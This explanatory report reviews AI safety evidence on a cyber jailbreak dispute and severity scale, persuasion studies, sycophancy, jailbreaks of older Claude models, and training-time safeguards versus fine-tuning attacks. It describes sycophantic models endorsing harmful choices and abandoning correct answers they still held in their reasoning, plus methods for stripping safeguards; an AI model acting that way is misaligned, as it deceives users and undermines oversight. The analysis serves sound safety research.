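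But export controls were a poor fit for this worry, because an American could have used the same bypass. A former contributor to the US government's AI Action Plan said the order might also cut off foreigners living in the United States, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. DW called the order a major escalation in a dispute that followed failed talks over military and intelligence uses of Anthropic's technology. The timing doesn't establish the government's motive, though it may have made the order look political.

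On the public evidence, the bypass looks too minor to justify 19 days without the model. The case for suspension depends on what officials feared might follow, which they didn't explain in the letter. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (no significant risk) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

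An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
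- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero.

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Assessors can raise this level but not lower it. For example, they can raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair is likely soon. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

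Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover it that month, when no other tool could find it, the capability gain and the severity would both have been high. If a jailbreak led a model to find the same flaw today, the level would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it and attackers would gain nothing.

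By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's bypass would probably also be rated CJS-0, since weaker models could produce everything in the report. The scale uses the same comparison with weaker models that Anthropic relied on in its dispute with the government. This comparison is a reasonable way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but it can hide a growing danger. If several companies release models without safeguards that can write advanced exploits, a jailbreak that exposes the same ability in Fable 5 will score lower, even as attacks become more common. The score also depends on what assessors have seen so far, so they may have to revise it when someone takes the technique further.

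Anthropic calls the scale an early draft. It has promised to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the highest severity, and to have a team monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It also invited outside researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and promised the US government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards before release.

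### Wider access, then a pause

Anthropic kept the two-version approach for its next release. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 was generally available by 1 September, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives qualifying security professionals access to advanced models with less blocking. They can apply for one of three levels of access, and existing Glasswing partners move to one of these. The filter can't reliably tell an authorised security test from a real attack by reading the request, and checking the person's identity and job gives Anthropic better evidence. But a programmer with an ordinary debugging question is unlikely to apply, so the filter may still block that question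 by mistake.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. By contrast, it had released Fable 5 in June with a filter that it knew was imprecise and planned to refine while the model was in use. Amodei also delayed the start of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

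## Persuasion and flattery

Anthropic could train its hacking filter on requests for ransomware and exploits. A persuasion filter would have far fewer clear examples to learn from, because people often ask chatbots for explanations and arguments, and a conversation that changes someone's mind may contain nothing false or forbidden. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of capabilities that could delay a release. Less than two weeks later, it had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. This fault was related to persuasion but much easier to fix.

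### Why persuasion is hard to filter

A stolen email or a working exploit shows that a safeguard has failed. Persuasion is a matter of degree, and a single answer rarely reveals it. Researchers usually ask people how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then compare people who talked to a persuasive chatbot with a control group whose chat was about something neutral:

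persuasive effect = average agreement after a persuasive chat − average agreement after a neutral chat

People's answers vary for many other reasons, so an effect of ten points can be seen only by averaging over many people. A developer who wanted to limit persuasion would also have to set a threshold, and there is no obvious point at which an effect becomes dangerous.

Persuasion serves good ends too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which AI persuaded people to reject conspiracy beliefs and another in which it persuaded them to adopt such beliefs. Training a model to be less convincing would probably weaken both effects. The model also lacks information about who is behind a request, so the same argument for a housing policy might go to a student preparing for a debate or to a campaign with thousands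 of fake accounts.

### Personalised debate

One early worry was that a chatbot would use personal information to choose the argument most likely to persuade each person. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with 900 people in 600 short online debates in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

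When GPT-4 had the personal details, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. This means that when the AI and the human opponent were not equally persuasive, the AI was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The 81.2% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%. Without the details, the odds were 21.9% higher with GPT-4 than with a human opponent, a difference that could have been chance. People who received the details did no better than people who didn't.

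Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally concluded that giving GPT-4 personal details made it more persuasive. Their *Author Correction* (September 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without the details is no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07, previously reported as 0.04). The finding that personalised GPT-4 beat human opponents still stands, but the experiment can't establish that personalisation was the reason.

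The debate format also limits what we can conclude from the result. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move towards the side they were assigned to argue. People who have just defended a position in public may be harder to persuade than people who are reading or chatting.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study later published in *Science*, compared possible sources of persuasive power. Its experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In each persuasive conversation, the model argued for a stance chosen in advance. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how many percentage points each factor added to the persuasive effect.

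| Factor | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion, on open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.59 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |

Personalisation had the smallest effect on persuasion, and post-training had a larger effect than model size, which weakens the case for controlling persuasion by controlling the largest models. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points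 to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

A routine update can change how persuasive a model is, whether or not the developer intends it. The newer of two versions of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points and the older by 8.62, though the researchers believe the two were the same size and differed only in post-training.

Gains in persuasion came with some loss of accuracy. The researchers used a language model to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its claims were also 12.5 points less accurate than the older version's. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination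 of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. So a safeguard that improved accuracy would make persuasion more honest but not necessarily weaker.

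### AI against expert persuaders

By 2026, AI was more persuasive than people who persuade others for a living or in competition. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with experts in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them. The best could win £1,000.

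| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 12.9 |

For the coaching, debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed their gap with the AI but didn't close it. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

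The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely.

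The share of false claims had almost no relationship to whether participants felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. User complaints alert developers to many other faults, but they are therefore unlikely to reveal this one.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. A single conversation seems to have little lasting effect, but people who talk to a chatbot every week may hear the argument again before its effect fades, though neither study tested this.

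### From attitudes to actions

A shift in stated attitude shows that a conversation changed how people answered a survey, but it doesn't show that anyone will act differently. Some people may have answered carelessly or given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, although an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain that way.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions directly in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments in which a chatbot promoted one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants who agreed to sign had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

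The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most differed from those that won the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, a true correlation of up to about 0.5 could still give that result, so the two effects may be moderately related. But telling the model to provide facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes and the worst of eight ways to win signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

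One explanation is that the two effects occur in different people. The chatbot changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, and won signatures mostly from those who did. A campaign that wants its supporters to act could therefore benefit from AI even if no opponent changes sides, and a test that measures only attitudes wouldn't detect this.

In one of the contests with experts, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

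These actions took little effort, and the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. None of the studies measured votes. Outside a survey, the main difficulty may be getting people to talk to a persuasive chatbot at all.

### OpenAI drops persuasion from its framework

OpenAI had planned a safeguard against persuasion well before most of these results. In December 2023, it first published its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, which listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks. Staff rated each new model from low to critical on each risk, and the company could not release a model that still rated high with its safeguards on.

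On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published a second version of its Preparedness Framework, which no longer tracks persuasion. It now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns persuasion to three other safeguards: the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave; restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations.

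OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives two main reasons for not tracking persuasion. The first is that persuasion doesn't meet the new criteria for a tracked risk. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must not have been possible at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. A severe harm is one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The second reason is that many of the problems call for solutions across society. OpenAI cites its work on standards and state laws for showing where AI-made content comes from.

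OpenAI doesn't say which criteria persuasion fails. Measurability can hardly be one of them, since OpenAI had been rating persuasion and outside researchers have measured it repeatedly. Cost is debatable, because AI can now outperform canvassers paid £140 an hour. Persuasion has more trouble meeting the definition of severity. Interference in an election could lead to deaths or huge losses, but only through a long chain of events that no pre-release test could trace. The evidence on the final criterion is mixed, because opinions seem to drift back within months but the result of an election held in the meantime stands.

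Critics objected at once. In Fortune's report on the change, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, said it ignored context, because persuasion could be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and those living under authoritarian governments. Both objections concern harms that may fall below OpenAI's threshold. A company can reasonably reserve its strictest process for catastrophes, but its other safeguards must then address all lesser harms.

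Later research casts doubt on how much those other safeguards can do. Labelling a message as AI-generated may not help much, since studies have not found that it makes the message less persuasive. About three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 guessed that it was an AI, and those who did moved further towards its position than those who didn't. If audiences can't pick out false claims either, the accuracy of persuasive AI depends mainly on the companies that build and deploy it, as Hackenburg and colleagues argue after their contests with experts. This favours safeguards that developers apply through training and testing.

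OpenAI can also enforce its usage rules only when it notices that somebody has broken them. It may notice a large influence campaign, which leaves traces across many accounts, but enforcement would not detect a model that became more persuasive in ordinary conversations after an update, as GPT-4o did between August 2024 and March 2025.

### Manipulation rules at other organisations

In July 2025, experts appointed by the European Commission completed a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Its safety chapter names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess. Companies that sign agree to reduce each risk to an acceptable level before releasing a model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

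In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm likely to result. A model that reaches the threshold has to pass a safety review before it goes on sale. Anthropic included tests involving influence campaigns in its 2026 system cards.

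| Organisation | What it does | Restricts or measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to April 2025 | Rated persuasion before release | Measured, and could block a release |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Sets usage rules and investigates misuse | Restricts use, with no limit on how persuasive a model may be |
| Google DeepMind | Tests against a threshold | Measures, and can restrict a model above the threshold |
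| EU code of practice | Requires signatories to assess and reduce the risk | Measures, and can restrict a signatory's model |
| Anthropic | Reports influence-campaign tests | Measures; its usage policy separately bans such campaigns |

The DeepMind threshold and the EU code both leave much to judgement. Words such as "substantially" and "acceptable" are too vague to settle whether a shift of 13 points on a housing policy is too much, and a developer that interprets its own threshold may never decide that a model has reached it. Both still make the developer consider the question before release.

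### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Unlike persuasion, flattery moves the model towards the user's view, but it can still affect what people believe and do.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in late April 2025, and the new version agreed with users and praised them far too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the new version as endorsing harmful ideas. Users posted examples online, including one in which ChatGPT praised a decision to stop taking medication.

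| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| 25 April | The release is complete |
| 27 April | OpenAI decides that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the earlier version |
| About 29 April | The rollback is complete |

The first mitigation came three days after the release began, and the full repair took about five days. Roughly 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed a great many of them.

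OpenAI traced the fault to post-training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

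OpenAI's standard tests didn't catch the model's sycophancy. The new version did well on prepared questions and in a trial with a small group of users. The trial was bound to miss the fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery makes people like them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It relied on the favorable results and released the update.

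Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems of personality and behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and user trials look good. For some releases, it planned an early trial with volunteers who would give direct feedback. OpenAI announced these changes within three weeks of relaxing its release rules for persuasion. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, describes a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy.

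### Why OpenAI could not do the same for persuasion

The rollback was quick because one recent update had caused the problem and OpenAI still had the previous version. Going back disrupted little for users, who had been using that version a week earlier. The fault was also easy to notice, because people got lavish praise for asking ordinary questions.

Developers cannot remove a model's ability to persuade by restoring an earlier version. Even the August 2024 GPT-4o shifted opinions by more than eight points, and a model old or small enough to persuade nobody would be of little use for anything else. If OpenAI restored the late March version in April 2025, users went back to one of the most persuasive models in the 2025 study, and the rollback may have fixed the flattery without reducing persuasion at all.

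The experiments suggest that one limit would work, because holding the AI to human speed and length cut its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. But this would make a chatbot slower and less informative for everyone, including people who want a long explanation, and the AI would still be as persuasive as a coached debating champion. A developer could apply the limit only to political conversations, but would then need a classifier to identify which conversations are political.

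### Flattery in current models

OpenAI's rollback ended an unusually bad episode, but milder flattery is still common. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models with an AI that played a stubborn, mistaken user and disputed the model's answers for up to 25 turns, with a new argument each time. The first set of 100 questions rested on false facts and the second on stereotypes. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the user's mistaken view.

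| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model got wrong at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the answers, including its own, which may have affected its score. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, but the results are already bad after five, and a test that stopped there would miss many of the failures.

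The models often gave in while their written reasoning still contained the right answer. Among models whose reasoning the researchers could read, this happened in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, correctly explained that traffic lights detect the metal in cars, then agreed on the twelfth turn that they use weight sensors. In its reasoning, the model had identified agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Teaching models more facts won't fix this kind of failure. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with a model weakening its position.

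Evidence conflicts on whether sycophancy is getting worse. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no increase over time. But Gubailovsky reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that a Stanford study found worse sycophancy in newer models, even though nearly half of the known weaknesses it tracked had disappeared. The studies may be measuring different things, since Conlon and Schwardmann looked only at first replies to requests for advice on decisions.

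*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 in Anthropic's own audit, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Anthropic gave no margin of error, so this apparent slight improvement may mean little. The audit looks for unprompted praise, agreement and apology, which are different faults from giving way under pressure.

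Researchers also disagree about how much harm flattery does. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, summarises a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published in *Science* in March 2026. Eleven models endorsed the behaviour of people asking for advice 49 percentage points more often than human advisers did. In experiments with 2,405 people, those who talked to a sycophantic AI became more certain they were right and less willing to apologise after a conflict. They also trusted that AI more and wanted to use it again, which gives developers a commercial reason to leave some flattery in.

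Conlon and Schwardmann found a more reassuring effect. Their 1,500 participants said which way they leaned on matters such as investments and gifts before making their decisions. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than those who had no chat. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82.3% had predicted the opposite. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot even more flattering, it brought participants less close together, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

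The two studies are compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the Stanford experiments compared a flattering AI with one designed not to flatter, so they show the effect of flattery but not whether people would have done better without AI. People may also discount a chatbot's enthusiasm when choosing an investment but welcome it after a quarrel with a friend.

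## Old versions, open weights and safeguards built into training

When OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, ChatGPT's users got the earlier version back within days. Many repairs reach fewer people, because a business may still use an older model or reach the model through the API instead of the developer's app, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Safeguards built in during training are part of every copy of the model, and several experiments have compared their durability with that of safeguards added afterwards.

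### Older versions still on sale

In August 2026, TechCrunch directly asked Claude Opus 4.6 for sexually explicit text ten times, and the model complied every time, although Anthropic's rules forbid such content. An anonymous researcher in Britain had also got past the model's safeguards through a longer role-play conversation. DoNews' *Claude Opus 4.6 被曝易遭越狱生成露骨色情内容*, a machine-written summary of TechCrunch's report, adds that the researcher's technique also worked on Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5, but not on Opus 4.7 or Opus 5.

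Opus 4.6 was six months old and still in heavy use. Ray and Scott, in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*, put its traffic at roughly 1.17 million API requests on one day in August. Anthropic sold all three vulnerable models through its API, and two were also available from Microsoft and Amazon, according to Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026). Willison cites July billing data from companies that use the payment firm Ramp. Opus 4.6 accounted for 6.9% of their spending on Anthropic's models, and models numbered 4.7 or lower together accounted for about 20%.

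The researcher reported the problem through Anthropic's bug bounty programme and got only automated replies, according to Ray and Scott. DoNews reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk, classed it as a low-harm jailbreak and said that its safeguards were improving with each new version. Anthropic's reply included no commitment to improve Opus 4.6 itself. Customers could get better safeguards by moving to Opus 4.7 or later, but Opus 4.6 was still on sale in November. The earliest date on which Anthropic might retire it is 5 February 2027 (Dubach, 2026, *claude opus 4.6 anthropics new flagship ai model for agentic coding*), more than five months after TechCrunch's report.

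Anthropic's rating is reasonable if the readers are adults, since explicit fiction does far less damage than help with a weapon. Begeek's worry is about minors, who may use products that other companies have built on the API. Anthropic requires those companies to add safeguards, so protecting minors depends largely on whether they do. Withdrawing the model early would have disrupted businesses that had built and tested products on it. Anthropic could instead have put a separate filter in front of the old version, though the filter would have wrongly refused some requests, for instance from novelists.

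### The app and the API

The same model can behave differently in a developer's own app and on its API. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 both with no system prompt, as an API customer might use it, and with nearly the same system prompt as Claude.ai.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests that got a harmless answer | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Child safety conversations handled appropriately | 86% | 99% |
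| Suicide and self-harm conversations handled appropriately | 69% | 90% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.09% | 0.47% |

Single harmful requests got a harmful answer about two and a half times as often on the API as in the app. The gap was wider in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, although each figure for those conversations has a margin of error of nine points. Before release, Anthropic had rewritten the app's system prompt to correct faults its testers found in such conversations. The new instructions told the model to keep its replies short where appropriate, not to name methods of self-harm, and to leave diagnosis to professionals. Anthropic encourages API customers to write similar instructions but leaves that to them. Similarly, OpenAI's first check on image addresses protected only people using ChatGPT in a web browser.

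The system prompt probably doesn't explain the whole difference. On Claude.ai, Opus 5 always reasons before it answers, while the API figures average over tests with and without reasoning. Anthropic also ran both sets of tests without the live monitoring it uses in its products, so the gap customers face could be larger or smaller.

Applying the app's instructions to every API customer would also have a drawback, because the model refused harmless requests about five times as often in the app as through the API. The rate in the app was still below half a percent, but a medical charity or a content moderation company might have good reason to want fuller answers on these subjects.

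### Open weights

A developer that hosts its own model can eventually retire a faulty version, but it can't retire one whose weights it has published, because other people have copies on their own computers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that once weights are published, nobody can roll back every copy. The developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

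Whoever runs the model also controls the safeguards. A classifier is a separate program, so a user can leave it out. Safety training is part of the parameters, but a user can reverse it by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the user chooses. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the parameters slightly after a small batch of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few hundred steps are often enough to restore a suppressed ability, at negligible cost. Fine-tuning for an honest purpose can also remove the safeguards by accident, for example when a company adapts a model to its own documents.

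Safeguards on these models are effective only to the extent that they resist tampering. One way to achieve this is to prevent the model from ever learning the dangerous material.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, compared this approach with suppressing the knowledge later. (This is Kyle O'Brien of the research group EleutherAI, not the O'Brien of *Deployment corrections*.) They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design but differed in what the researchers had removed from the text. As a stand-in for real weapons knowledge, the researchers used knowledge of less dangerous facts about viruses, toxins and laboratory techniques, which the public test WMDP-Bio measures.

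They filtered the text in up to two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 biology papers. A program searched the training documents for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, read the flagged documents and decided which ones to remove.

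The "strong" filter removed everything the keyword search had flagged, without using the classifier. The "weak" filter did the same for most of training but used the classifier in the final phase, when the model trains on higher-quality text. The weak filter removed 5.0% of the documents in that phase, compared with 9.4% for the strong filter. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

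Many WMDP-Bio questions are easy to guess. Choosing the longest answer every time scores 46%, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered model 34.7% and the weakly filtered model 33.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. In a harder format, where the model couldn't compare the choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge, as the weakly filtered model scored 44.7% on a broad test called MMLU and the unfiltered model scored 45.7%.

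For comparison, the researchers added circuit breaking, which makes a model disrupt its own harmful answers, to the unfiltered model. In a second version, they also disturbed the model's internal activity during training to bring out the unwanted knowledge, then trained the model to suppress it. Before anyone tampered with the models, these late safeguards worked about as well as filtering. The table shows how filtering and circuit breaking held up under attack.

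| Attack | Filtered training text | Circuit breaking added later |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Lasted less than a tenth as long |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | No change | Soon stopped working |
| Sixteen sample questions and answers in the prompt | Some resistance | More resistance |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | No protection | Held |
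| Fine-tuning, then the passage in the prompt | No protection | No protection |

The hostile fine-tuning used 305 million tokens, and the researchers found no earlier study of this kind with as many steps. The Wikipedia result may matter more in practice, because circuit breaking failed there without anyone trying to defeat it.

Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary, because they could still understand facts they lacked. An agent with a web browser could therefore look up much of what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search without the model, though a beginner might still benefit from having the model explain the results.

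Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the supplied passage and gave the best protection overall. The combination still failed when the attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage. The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology, but this often raised its score instead of lowering it.

A company that hosts its own model could use this weakness to its advantage by training a filtered model for everyone, keeping the sensitive biology in a separate database, and connecting the model to that database only for trusted users.

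### Safety Pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used early training to shape how a model behaves. Their models were smaller, with 1.7 billion parameters. A classifier scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the researchers then did four things with the harmful part:

- They had a language model rewrite text that scored 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the risks.
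- They turned text that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why.
- They rewrote those refusals as educational articles about ethics.
- They scattered a warning tag through harmful passages, so that the model would learn to connect the tag with harm. When the finished model writes an answer, the software can discard continuations that seem likely to lead to the tag.

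Every model, including one trained on ordinary web text, then received the same kind of safety post-training. Afterwards, they all resisted most harmful requests. The researchers next fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety, and attacked it again.

| Text used in pretraining | Attacks that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
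| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and ethics articles | 20.0% |
| The full method, with warning tags | 8.4% |

Removing the harmful text made the model slightly easier to attack. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful requests doesn't learn how to respond to them. When they added the warning tags only in post-training, about 30% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 8% when the tags were there from the start. The timing of the tags probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The late-tagged model had ordinary pretraining, so it had probably also missed the rewritten text and refusals, and those alone had lowered the rate to 20%.

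The paper gives two accounts of how this affected usefulness. Its introduction mentions a modest rise in false refusals, but the section on the test, which used 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, reports no such rise.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of these 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Hostile fine-tuning worked almost as well on the filtered model as on the other, and a prompt full of harmful examples worked considerably better on the filtered model. They suggest that filtering works for knowledge but not for behaviour. A model can't recite a laboratory procedure it never learned, but it needs no special facts to be abusive or comply with a bad request. This would also explain why training on the safest text alone did so badly. Their test provides little evidence about the rewritten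 text, refusals and tags, which gave Maini and colleagues most of their improvement.

### Results from 2026

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, got similar results with a different subject. They removed individual words and phrases, rather than whole documents, to keep medicine out of models while preserving biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one-thirtieth when they removed whole documents. It scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Undoing the filter took ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as undoing a leading method of unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

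Filtering had a larger effect on larger models in this study. Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one, so knowing less about a subject doesn't always make a model harder to control.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, got a less encouraging result. They studied protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words and which biologists use to predict how mutations affect a protein. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins.

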